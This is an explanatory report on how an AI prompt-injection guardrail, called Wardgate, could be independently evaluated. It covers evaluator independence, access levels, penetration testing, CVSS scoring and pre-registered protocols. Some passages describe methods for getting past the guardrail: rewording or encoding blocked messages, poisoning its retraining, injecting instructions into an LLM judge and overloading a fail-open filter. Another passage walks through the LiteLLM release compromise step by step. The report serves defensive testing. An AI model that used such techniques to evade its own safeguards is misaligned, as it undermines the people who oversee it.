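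Under AEF-1, the evaluator must have enough technical access to assess the characteristics under test. The system's provider must not control the evaluator's organisation or finances. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy and disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including any stake that a competitor of the provider holds in it. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, an evaluator of biological risks, were early adopters.

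The Forum returned to the subject after several AI companies' leaders called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Its open letter of 18 September 2026, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), has over a hundred signatories, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan. It sets five conditions:

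1. **Independence.** No frontier AI company owns or governs the evaluator, does other significant business with it or makes any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. **Several viewpoints.** Companies embed more than one organisation and let evaluators report where they disagree.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators can speak to the company's board without a filter and publish their evidence. Redactions are time-limited and only for listed reasons, such as privacy and security.
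4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators have some defence against lawsuits, and funding that will survive an unflattering report.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get what the company's own highly privileged employees get, apart from sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

Companies have met these conditions unevenly. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access" and that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-level access. OpenAI's programme, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a firm that studies the internal workings of models. Researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new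 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seems to conflict with the letter's third condition, although Transluce's chief executive signed the letter in a personal capacity. OpenAI's board-level safety committee, which could act on the findings, will still receive them unredacted. Even so, an organisation that helped to write the minimum conditions accepted weaker terms in its first contract, which suggests that evaluators have little bargaining power.

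### Bak-Coleman's objections

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these standards give a false impression of independence. In his first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), he traced the money and careers that connect the Forum's twelve member organisations to AI companies and to charities in the effective altruism movement, which funds much work on AI risk. People involved in the project then pointed him to AEF-1. He responded on 3 December with *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), which goes through the standard's gaps.

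**Recent jobs and job offers.** AEF-1's checklist asks whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Someone who left the provider last month, or who is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, a METR evaluator was in talks about a job at Anthropic during the October assessment, and METR's checklist still recorded "No". He is right that the question misses such cases, but AEF-1 also has a general duty to disclose potential conflicts, which seems to clearly cover job talks. METR did report these talks in its disclosure section, which is Bak-Coleman's source. The general duty worked less well in another of his examples, in which a researcher had recently moved from OpenAI to METR and METR's checklist for a report covering OpenAI did not mention it. People tend to answer the questions on the form,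 so the Forum could fix this by adding a question about recent jobs and job talks, with a time limit such as the 48 months that the journal *PNAS* uses.

**Competitors' stakes.** AEF-1 bars "the system provider" from controlling the evaluator but does not mention control by the provider's rivals. A rival's shareholding must be disclosed but doesn't prevent the evaluation. Bak-Coleman objects to this gap and gives the example of Goodfire, which is assessing OpenAI and took an investment from Anthropic in 2025. He notes that the public announcements don't say whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The gap would matter for Wardgate too, since a rival guardrail company could own the testing firm and would gain from a bad result. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology have a stricter rule for their guideline panels. A member with ties to the maker of a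 competing product may join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations.

**Relatives and friends.** AEF-1 covers shares held by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant. Bak-Coleman describes a hypothetical case in which a company's founder gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and sets up an evaluator that their father's charity funds. The father has also invested in the company. None of the checklist's specific questions would reveal these conflicts. The general duty should, if the founder is honest, but people most need a checklist when they would rather not think about a conflict. The checklist could easily add parents, siblings and adult children, but adding friends and former colleagues would be harder because nearly everyone in such a small field would have something to declare.

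**Future access.** An evaluator who needs the company's permission for the next assessment has a reason to be lenient in this one. AEF-1's ban on control doesn't cover this, since a company can decline to invite an evaluator back without controlling anything. METR says it depends on good relations with companies, and that this influenced its decision to allow silent exits and made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it "refrained from making an unflattering claim" that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Transluce's pilot has the same weakness, because a larger assessment with broader access is due to follow in early 2027 and the two sides have not settled the details.

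An evaluator's need for future access is the most serious of the four problems because disclosing it does not remove it. A contract can reduce the problem by granting several rounds of access at the start and barring the vendor from cancelling them after a bad report. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Transluce's published percentages only partly solve this.

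Bak-Coleman goes too far when he calls the evaluations "clearly captured". His cases show ties and missing disclosures, but he doesn't identify a finding that changed because of them. METR's admission is closer to direct evidence, but it concerns marginal claims in a report whose conclusions METR stands by. Still, a reader outside the company could rarely tell that a finding had been softened, so the lack of examples isn't very reassuring.

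### What each level of access can support

Even a fully independent evaluator can't say much about why a product fails if they see only its verdicts. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities, which they believe match the three standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The table applies these levels to Wardgate.

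| Level | What a laboratory gives the evaluator | What Wardgate's vendor would give | What a good test could then support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1, black-box | Queries and outputs, with minimal information | Verdicts only | Which attacks got through, and error rates against an attacker who sees only verdicts |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal signals and substantial information | Scores, the cut-off, the rule that fired and a description of the training data | Why attacks got through, and whether the vendor tested on messages too like its training data |
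| AL3, white-box | Full access to the model's internals and comprehensive information | Code, model weights and training data | How Wardgate fares against an attacker who has a copy of it |

More access makes a clean result more convincing. An AL1 tester who finds no bypass may not have known where to look. An AL3 tester can calculate which small changes to a blocked message would lower its score and try them, so finding no bypass is stronger evidence. Neither result proves that no bypass exists. A bypass found at AL1 is just as real as one found at AL3, and arguably more worrying, because an ordinary attacker could have found it.

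*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions. It recommends that auditors examine a laboratory's whole organisation, including its security and its internal use of models.

- **AAL-1** is the peak of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. The conclusion amounts to "this system behaved as follows, if what the company told us is true".
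- **AAL-2** involves more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements, so the auditor can also draw conclusions about risks across the company.
- **AAL-3** would leave still fewer of the company's assumptions unchecked, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let the auditor rule out materially significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

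Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which their findings hold, and the findings to expire when those conditions change.

Both schemes are designed for frontier laboratories, and parts of them, such as auditing how a developer allocates its computing power, make little sense for Wardgate's vendor, which has 20 staff and one guardrail. The separation of model access, information and time still applies directly, as does the practice of stating the level on the front of the report. Laboratories worry that evaluators with deep access could leak secrets worth billions or misuse a dangerous model, but a guardrail's weights are worth less and can't help anyone build a weapon. A leak would still help attackers get past Wardgate, so the evaluator might work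 on a locked machine at the vendor's office.

Deception may also be easier to rule out. An evaluator could build Wardgate from its source code and check that the result matches the product on sale, which no outsider could do with a frontier model that took months to train. But a small vendor will find it harder to get independent funding. Philanthropists pay for much of the testing of frontier models but have little reason to pay for a test of Wardgate, so the vendor will probably have to pay for it, which brings back the conflict of interest.

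### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, India. The state required certain industrial plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 plants (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly assigned about half to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

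Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, so they had no need to please the plant. Independent technicians also back-checked the audits by revisiting a random sample of plants soon afterward and repeating some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors could earn more if their readings agreed with the back-checks.

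Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

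The trial shows that ordinary commercial pressure can make most of an audit market useless, and that changing the rules can repair much of the damage. It doesn't show which change caused the improvement, because the treated plants got random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. A scheme that copied only the central payment might achieve much less.

Gujarat's auditors were also backed by a regulator that could punish a plant for breaking a numerical limit, whereas no regulator sets a minimum detection rate for guardrails. But back-checking suits software better than factory emissions. Emissions vary from day to day, so an auditor and a back-checker may get different readings even if both are honest. A second tester should be able to reproduce most of Wardgate's results almost exactly by using the same build, stored messages and recorded settings.

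A central body would not need to repeat every test to catch falsified reports. If it re-ran the tests behind one report in five, chosen at random, an evaluator who had falsified ten reports would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of having at least one of them checked. Re-running the same messages would expose invented numbers but not a test that was too easy, so the central body should also add some new attacks of its own.

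### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Several proposals would bring some of Gujarat's arrangements to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* argues that safety claims for AI systems rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. This is true of most of the market, though METR also evaluates models after release without the developer's involvement. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit evaluators, provide funding and protect their independence. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a shared AI Assessment Fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modelled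 on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States.

With a common fund, an evaluator's income would no longer depend on satisfying one vendor. If the industry ran the fund, evaluators might still hesitate to upset the industry as a whole, an objection that applies to the second proposal. Vendors could instead pay into the fund without choosing its board. The board, made up of buyers, insurers and independent researchers, could set the fees and assign competent evaluators by lot. The Center for Democracy and Technology, in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, warns that a badly built assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A fund that paid evaluators centrally but let vendors pick them would be one such system, because it would give the old arrangement official standing.

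Cost is a smaller obstacle than it looks. If a thorough guardrail test cost £50,000 (an invented but plausible figure), testing all 457 companies in Prompt Security's directory every year would cost about £23 million. Testing a random tenth of them each year would cost £2.3 million, and every vendor would know it might be tested. A lack of skilled evaluators may limit testing before a lack of money does, and assigning evaluators at random works poorly when only three firms can do the work and two of them have a conflict of interest.

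Paying evaluators from a central fund also doesn't settle how much access they get or whether they may publish. A vendor could contribute to the fund and still offer only a week's black-box access under a restrictive confidentiality agreement. In Gujarat the plants had to admit the auditor because the state required the audit, whereas a guardrail vendor can usually refuse. Until a law compels vendors to take part, buyers have the most leverage. The bank could make its purchase conditional on a test by an evaluator of its choice, on AEF-1 terms and with a right to publish. It would have to pay for the test or find other banks to share the cost, but the evaluator would then be working for a customer that, unlike the vendor, wants to hear about bypasses before signing.

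## Penetration testing of an AI safety product

A guardrail brings a security risk of its own. Wardgate has to read every message between the bank's customers and the chatbot, and it may keep the blocked ones for staff to review. Many such products also hold access keys for the AI models behind them. An attacker who took over Wardgate could read customers' messages, run up bills on the bank's model account and switch off the filter, leaving the bank worse off than if it had never bought a guardrail. Counting the attacks Wardgate blocks would not reveal this risk, so the vendor also needs a penetration test.

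### The LiteLLM compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source AI gateway. Companies route their requests to many AI models through it so that they can control access, keep logs and apply guardrails in one place. It sits where Wardgate would sit and holds the same kinds of secrets. In October 2026 an attacker used LiteLLM's own release system to send malware to its users. Jensen and Wang (2026), who work for the company behind LiteLLM, describe the steps of the attack in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*.

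On 27 May the company accidentally put a configuration file in a public code repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental internal tool for running AI agents. Staff soon noticed, overwrote the file and recognised that the key should be revoked, but nobody revoked it.

On 10 October the attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a login token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. The token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub account and carried the owner's full rights, although the agents needed a token only to propose code changes. GitHub does not require someone who holds such a token to log in again before making sensitive changes. The attacker used the token to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.

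The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch a malicious package. This change needed an approval that the attacker couldn't get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the approval requirement. Releases normally also needed approval from a special account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to get bug fixes out faster, so any two engineers could trigger and approve a release. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang point out that the attacker could have removed the rule anyway with the owner's token, though this would have been easier to detect.

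At 11:40 UTC on 21 October, LiteLLM's pipeline published version 1.107.0, which contained malware that stole credentials. Staff noticed shortly before 13:00 and had removed it from the public registries by 14:20. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites an estimate by Wiz, a cloud-security company, of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could reach. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, and LiteLLM says the attack did not affect customers on its private enterprise release. Checking the software's signature would probably not have protected other users, because the pipeline signed the malicious version too.

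This was LiteLLM's second compromise of the year. In March, attackers had uploaded two malicious versions directly to the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the probable cause to Trivy, a security scanner that the company ran on its own code. The company responded with a new release pipeline and had an outside firm, Veria Labs, review its previous 20 versions. LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) reports that the firm found no sign of compromise. The review covered only existing versions, so it could not have prevented the second attack, which began with a key the company exposed two months later.

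### What there is to attack

Most of Wardgate is ordinary software, and an attacker may find those parts easier to break than the detector.

| Part of Wardgate | What a tester would try to do |
| --- | --- |
| Login and administrator console | Get in with a default password, or change the blocking rules from an ordinary account |
| Programming interface | Use it without a valid key, or send input that the database treats as a command |
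| Separation between customers | Read one bank's messages while logged in as another |
| Stored prompts and audit logs | Read them without permission, find passwords in them, or erase the traces of an attack |
| Custom rules | Write a rule that runs code on the server |
| Dependencies and release process | Find an outdated component, an exposed key or a way to publish an altered version |

LiteLLM had flaws in several of these places in 2026. The code that checked users' keys was open to SQL injection, so an attacker could read the gateway's database without logging in. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026). The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), rates the flaw's technical impact as "total".

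Two other flaws were in the guardrail features. If a customer's custom guardrail returned the whole request as its result, LiteLLM could write the API keys in that request into its logs in plain text. Cohen and Shriki (2026) found in *Off Guard* that the feature for writing guardrails as code let a logged-in attacker take full control of the server. The login requirement gave little protection on some gateways, because nearly one in ten of the roughly 3,000 internet-facing gateways that Wiz scanned accepted a default master key or required no login.

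The detector is the most obvious AI-specific target. Testers reword, encode or reformat a blocked message until the detector lets it through, and they look for text it doesn't process, such as the end of a very long document. If the vendor retrains the detector on customers' corrections, testers also check whether a dishonest customer could submit false corrections that make it allow attacks. If the guardrail uses a second language model as a judge, that model has to process the attacker's text, which can include instructions to the judge as well as to the chatbot.

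Testers also need to know what happens when Wardgate times out or crashes. If the chatbot then accepts messages unchecked (it "fails open"), an attacker can remove the guardrail by overloading it. If it refuses all messages ("fails closed"), the attacker can shut down the bank's chatbot. Faults at LiteLLM show how easily a gateway can stop working. In April, the program could freeze for up to two minutes when it lost contact with a database, and customers' hosting systems then killed it. In September, one customer's gateways repeatedly ran out of memory, partly because a developer had passed some records through a function that hides passwords. No attacker caused either outage, but a tester could try to produce the same conditions.

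Most of the table applies to a governance platform, even if it has no detector to evade. Its connections to the bank's other AI systems may carry wide permissions, and its audit log is a target for anyone who wants to hide a policy breach.

CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security-testing firms, also defines the scope of testing broadly. *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026) reports that its August 2026 standard covers the model, data sources, memory, tools, interfaces and the downstream systems that the AI's outputs affect. A firm must also hold or apply for CREST's ordinary penetration-testing accreditation, which makes sense because much of the product is ordinary software.

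### From scope to testing

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* sets out eight steps, from defining objectives and scope to retesting after repairs. Suppose Wardgate's vendor hires two testers for ten working days.

**Scope.** The vendor supplies a diagram of the system and a list of its components, and receives a written scope that both sides sign. The vendor may prefer to offer only the finished product for testing, but a test of LiteLLM's gateway alone would not have covered the internal tool that held the owner's token. A summer test that covered LiteLLM's public code might well have found the master key, because overwritten files can remain retrievable from a public repository and testers routinely search such places for keys. Wardgate's scope should therefore include the vendor's public code and release process. If ten days is too short to test everything, the report should list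 what the testers skipped, since OWASP AI Exchange counts gaps in coverage as findings.

The **rules of engagement** set out what the testers may do, when, and whom they call if something breaks. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) needed such rules for *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, in which ten professionals attacked a live university network of about 8,000 machines. The participants had to avoid destructive actions and stay within listed parts of the network. The university's disclosure policy gave them legal protection, and the researchers had a procedure for halting the test. The rules are easier to write for Wardgate because it has no customers yet. The vendor can give the testers a full copy loaded with invented banks and let them crash it. It can also provide written permission and an emergency contact. The testers tell the vendor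 which network addresses they will use, so that it can tell their attacks from real ones.

**Access.** The choice between black-, grey- and white-box access depends partly on the time available. With only ten days, black-box testing wastes time, because the testers might spend three days working out what an engineer could explain in an hour. A reasonable compromise is for the testers to spend one day as outsiders, then nine with the documentation, the source code and accounts at two invented banks. They need the second bank to check whether one customer can read another's data.

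**Reconnaissance.** The testers list every address, interface and software version they can find and give the list to the vendor. It may include a forgotten test server. They also confirm that each control works in normal use. Without this check, OWASP AI Exchange explains, a tester cannot tell a control that fails under attack from one that never worked. Much of this stage is now automated. According to CREST, testing firms use AI mainly for reconnaissance, analysis and reporting, and rely on people for the riskier stages.

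The testers work through the parts of the product and try to combine small flaws into a serious one, as the LiteLLM attacker did. They send attacks through the interface the bank's chatbot will use, because an attack that beats the detector alone might fail against the whole product. They also hide instructions in documents and upload the documents as a customer would, so that the text goes through the same processing. The vendor supplies an engineer to answer questions and restart crashed systems. The testers tell the vendor about any critical flaw the day they find it.

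### Scoring severity

Testers usually rank flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 was still the most used in 2024, according to *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024), although version 4.0 was already out. In version 3.1 the tester picks a category for each of eight factors, seven of which have numerical values:

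exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)]

AV is higher if the attack works over a network, AC if the attack is simple, PR if the attacker needs no account, and UI if nobody else has to act, for example by clicking a link. C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity (whether data stays correct) and availability. The base score is the sum of exploitability and impact, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. The eighth factor, scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component. If it does, a different formula gives a higher score. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or above are rated critical.

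Suppose a tester sends Wardgate the same attack 50 times. Wardgate blocks it 49 times and lets it through once, and the chatbot reveals confidential customer records. Anyone on the internet can send the message, so AV, PR and UI are all 0.85. The loss of confidentiality is high (0.56), while I and A are zero.

The tester still has to decide whether the attack's complexity is low (0.77) or high (0.44). Resending a message takes no skill, which suggests low complexity, but success depends on luck that the attacker doesn't control, which suggests high complexity. The score is 7.5 with low complexity (exploitability 3.89, impact 3.60) and 5.9 with high complexity. The tester must also decide whether a flaw in Wardgate that leads the chatbot to leak data has affected another component.

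| | Low complexity | High complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage counted as within one component | 7.5 (high) | 5.9 (medium) |
| Damage counted as spreading | 8.6 (high) | 6.8 (medium) |

Two honest testers could therefore give the same flaw different ratings, and neither rating would depend on the attack's success rate of one in 50. An attack that worked half the time could get the same score as one that worked one time in 5,000.

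CVSS has other problems with AI. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) scored a general weakness in machine-learning algorithms at the maximum of 10.0, even with the effect on confidentiality set to none, and judged that score probably unreasonable. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) notes that an AI system's flaws can change as it learns, and that some harms, such as worse decisions, do not fit CVSS's three impact categories well. Scores are an imperfect guide even for ordinary software. Studies cited in *On Predicting Vulnerability Severity Using In-Context Learning* (2026) found that organisations initially scored and prioritised only a small fraction of exploited flaws correctly.

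A better report would give the success rate beside the score, as OWASP AI Exchange recommends, and calculate how long an attack would take. One success in 50 tries suggests a rate of 2%. If each try is independent, an attacker needs 228 tries for a 99% chance of succeeding at least once, which takes 38 minutes at one try every ten seconds. Fifty tries are too few to measure the rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%. Even at 0.05%, the attacker would need only about 26 hours for the same chance. The flaw is serious at any rate in that range, unless something stops the attacker from trying again. If Wardgate locked out a visitor after 20 blocked messages, the chance of success at a 2% rate would fall to about a third, although the attacker could return from another address.

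If the tester instead sent 50 different wordings and one got through, the next step is to resend that one, because it may work every time. If it does, an attacker would need to find it only once and could post it online for others to use, so reporting a 2% success rate would be badly misleading.

### Report, repair and retest

The report gives the steps to reproduce each flaw, the version affected, the evidence, the severity and a suggested fix. The vendor receives a draft, points out factual errors and commits to dates for the fixes. Buyers need less detail while a flaw is unfixed, but they should at least see the scope, the number of tester-days and the number of flaws at each severity.

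After the repairs, the vendor supplies a new build and the testers repeat the successful attacks. For an ordinary flaw, such as a page that opens without a password, one or two tries may be enough. A flaw that appears at random takes many more. If the repair did nothing and the attack still worked 2% of the time, there would be a 36% chance (0.98^50) that 50 tries would all fail. The testers would need 149 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

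The vendor may also have blocked only the exact wording in the report, so the testers should try new variants. They should check that the repair hasn't made Wardgate block many more harmless messages. The vendor then receives a final letter that lists each flaw as repaired, partly repaired or open.

### What a clean report supports

A clean report means that particular testers, with a particular scope and amount of time, found no serious flaw in one version of the product. How reassuring that is depends on how many flaws a typical tester misses, and Lin and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on this. In their study, ten professionals found 49 different valid flaws in the same network. Individual testers found between 3 and 13, with an average of about seven, or a seventh of the group's total. Most participants found the same two flaws, but most of the others were each found by only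 one or two people.

Participants' success did not correlate with the time they spent actively working. Some misses were almost accidental. For example, one tester noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. The human testers' browsers would not load an old server's login page, so none of them got in, but the researchers' AI system, ARTEMIS, broke in from the command line. ARTEMIS missed a critical flaw because exploiting it involved a graphical interface, while eight of the ten people found it. ARTEMIS ran on models from 2025, and newer ones would probably miss less.

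The study probably overstates the problem for a product like Wardgate. Participants had at most ten hours of active work on a huge network, while most commercial tests last one to two weeks. Two people could cover a much larger share of one small product in that time. Every participant found at least one critical flaw, so any one of them could have shown that the network was insecure. But a test that finds nothing serious is much weaker evidence that a product is secure.

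The vendor can roughly estimate how many flaws remain by having the two testers work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one finds eight flaws, the other finds six, and four are on both lists. The second tester found half of the first one's flaws, so perhaps that tester found half of all the flaws, which would make 12 in total. The pair found ten, leaving about two. If only one flaw were on both lists, the same calculation would give 48 in total, with 35 still to find. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way. The method tends to underestimate the number of flaws in software, because both testers find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones.

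A clean report also goes out of date quickly. LiteLLM relaxed its release rule in the week of the attack, so a tester who examined the process in September would have recorded the stricter rule. A clean report doesn't establish how often Wardgate catches attacks, either. Testers choose attacks they think will work and stop when one does, so their success rate doesn't show how often attacks would succeed in the bank's traffic or across a fixed set of attacks.

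## Academic evaluation against a pre-registered protocol

To learn how often Wardgate fails, the bank needs an evaluation with many attacks and many harmless messages. University researchers are well placed to run one, since they know how to design experiments and usually want to publish what they find. But they may prefer a low score, because a paper showing that a popular guardrail fails is more exciting than one showing that it works about as advertised. The vendor wants a high score, and an evaluation gives both of them many chances to shift the result without lying.

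Pre-registration removes many of those chances, because readers can compare the report with the plan the evaluator filed beforehand. Two commonly used registries, the Open Science Framework and AsPredicted, let researchers keep a plan private until they choose to release it.

### Choices made after seeing the results

Suppose an evaluator sends Wardgate 400 attacks and it misses 20, a detection rate of 95%. The vendor asks to go through the misses. Eight happened because Wardgate timed out on a busy test server. Seven were partly in Spanish, and the vendor claims to cover only English. Four were so clumsy that the chatbot would have ignored them anyway. The evaluator agrees to leave out all 19. Wardgate has now missed one attack in 381, a detection rate of 99.7%.

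Each exclusion sounds reasonable, but the vendor found these reasons by looking only at the attacks Wardgate missed. Nobody asked whether some of the 380 attacks it caught were too easy to count. A researcher who wanted a striking failure could bias the result the other way by building the paper around the type of attack Wardgate handled worst.

The choice of metric can matter even more. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from research on how widely social media posts spread. A model that predicts whether a post will get at least ten re-posts can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts get that many. A model that predicts the number of re-posts explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first and present it as a success.

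Readers can rarely tell whether this has happened. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues looked at recent reports that the largest AI developers published with their models. The reports contained very little about why the developers chose particular tests, or whether they ran others and left them out.

### Two templates

The template from Hofman and colleagues is for people who build predictive models. They fit a model to training data, compare versions on validation data, and then measure the final version once on test data not used in the earlier steps. If they adjust the model after seeing the test score and try again, the new score will probably be too high.

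The developer fills in the form in two phases. Phase A, completed before any training, covers the research question, the outcome to predict, the inputs, the training and test data, any filtering, the metrics and the baselines. Phase B, completed after validation but before the test, covers the final method and its settings, any further analyses planned, any changes since phase A, and whether anyone has already had access to the test data. Wardgate's vendor could complete phase A before tuning the cut-off score and phase B before the evaluator opens the test set. The question about earlier access is the most important one for a guardrail, because one trained on the test messages could score very well on them and poorly on other messages.

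Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students who do machine-learning research. In 90-minute sessions, the students used a 2016 survey of American teenagers to predict signs of depression. Several needed reminders to commit to their variables or data cleaning before training began. One registered a method for filling in missing answers and decided during training that another would be better, but kept to the plan.

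The researchers asked what the students would do if the test score was lower than expected. Three would have kept to the plan. The other three described steps that reused the test data, although they had just filled in a form designed to prevent this. Five of the six saw benefits in registration. A study of six students with no comparison group can't show whether the form makes results more accurate, but it suggests that people who register a plan may not follow it. For Wardgate, the bank could hold the test set and release it only once.

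PREP-Eval covers a whole evaluation and suits outside evaluators better. It has six phases:

1. **Goals and objectives.** The evaluator states why the evaluation is happening, which system and version it covers, and how much uncertainty in the result is acceptable.
2. **Evaluation design.** The evaluator chooses the tests and the analysis, and justifies both.
3. **Project plan.** The evaluator sets out the stages, resources and expected outputs, then registers the plan.
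4. **Data collection.** The evaluator runs a pilot if one is needed, then the full test, and prepares the data.
5. **Data analysis.** The evaluator carries out the planned analysis and checks its assumptions.
6. **Conclusions and review.** The evaluator writes the final report and files it alongside the plan.

Before collecting data, the evaluator registers the project plan and everything from the first two phases, leaving out sensitive or irrelevant details such as staff names and exact dates. The plan can still change, for example if a pilot shows that the instructions confuse the testers. The evaluator records such changes and explains every departure from the plan in the final report.

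Carro and colleagues worked through six examples, five based on existing studies and one imaginary, which show how to fill in the protocol but do not test whether it improves an evaluation. They advise against using the protocol for very short projects, purely exploratory work and routine tests with settled methods. They also leave open who should receive the plans and how to handle proprietary information. Wardgate's vendor may well want to keep the plan private until launch. But an evaluator could then register several private plans and reveal only the one that gave the best result, so the plan's title, date and hash should be public from the start.

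### A protocol for Wardgate

The plan below tests the earlier claim that Wardgate 2.4 stops at least 99% of prompt-injection attacks, even when the attacker can try 50 versions of each, and blocks at most 1% of harmless messages.

Under the pre-registered protocol, the evaluator tests Wardgate 2.4 (SHA-256 hash [64 characters]) at its default cut-off, with document scanning on. The primary metrics are the share of attacks missed and the share of harmless messages blocked in a fixed test, and the share of goals reached in an adaptive test. For the fixed test, the evaluator draws 773 attacks at random from a large pool and adds 5,000 harmless customer messages. Two reviewers check every message before the test, and nobody removes any afterwards. The bank holds the file (SHA-256 hash [64 characters]), and the vendor sees none of the messages beforehand. The evaluator sends each message once,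 runs the test once in full and adds nothing. Wardgate misses an attack if it lets the attack past every check, even if the chatbot then ignores it. The fixed test supports 99% detection of single attempts if Wardgate misses no more than 3 attacks, and supports the 1% false-positive claim if it blocks no more than 38 harmless messages. In the adaptive test, six testers have the documentation and see every verdict, but do not have the code. Each tester has 50 goals, each of which is to make the chatbot reveal a particular planted secret, and may send up to 50 versions of an attack per goal. The test refutes the full 99% claim if the testers reach 7 or more of the 300 goals. It ends when they have finished or after 20 working days. The vendor does not change Wardgate during either test. If Wardgate times out or crashes, an attack that gets through counts as a miss, and a harmless message that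 does not get through counts as a false positive. If the evaluator's own equipment fails before a message reaches Wardgate, the evaluator logs the failure and resends the message. Whatever the results, the evaluator publishes them within 60 days, with the plan and every departure from it, and also publishes the fact if the vendor withdraws.

The hash of the test file lets the evaluator keep the attacks secret and still prove later that nobody swapped in easier or harder ones. If Wardgate runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor will see the messages as they arrive, so the evaluator can't treat the attacks as secret after that.

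The timeout rule would have settled the argument over the eight timeouts in the earlier example. A customer's messages arrive on busy servers too, and the bank cares whether an attack gets through. The ban on exclusions applies even if the reviewers let a bad message into the set by mistake, but the evaluator can also publish a second figure without that message, as long as the report labels that figure as unplanned.

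The stopping rule matters because repeated tests give a weak product several chances to pass. A guardrail that detects exactly 99% of attacks has about a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 attacks that allows no misses. If the evaluator could start again with fresh attacks after every failure, the guardrail's chance of passing within five tests would be about 22%.

### How many attacks are enough

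If Wardgate misses a share p of attacks, and the attacks are independent, it has a (1 − p)^n chance of catching all n of them. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 100 attacks with no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as about 3%. Supporting "at least 99% detected" requires an upper bound of 1% or lower, which takes 299 attacks without a miss. With 298, a guardrail with a 1% miss rate would have a slightly greater than 5% chance of catching them all.

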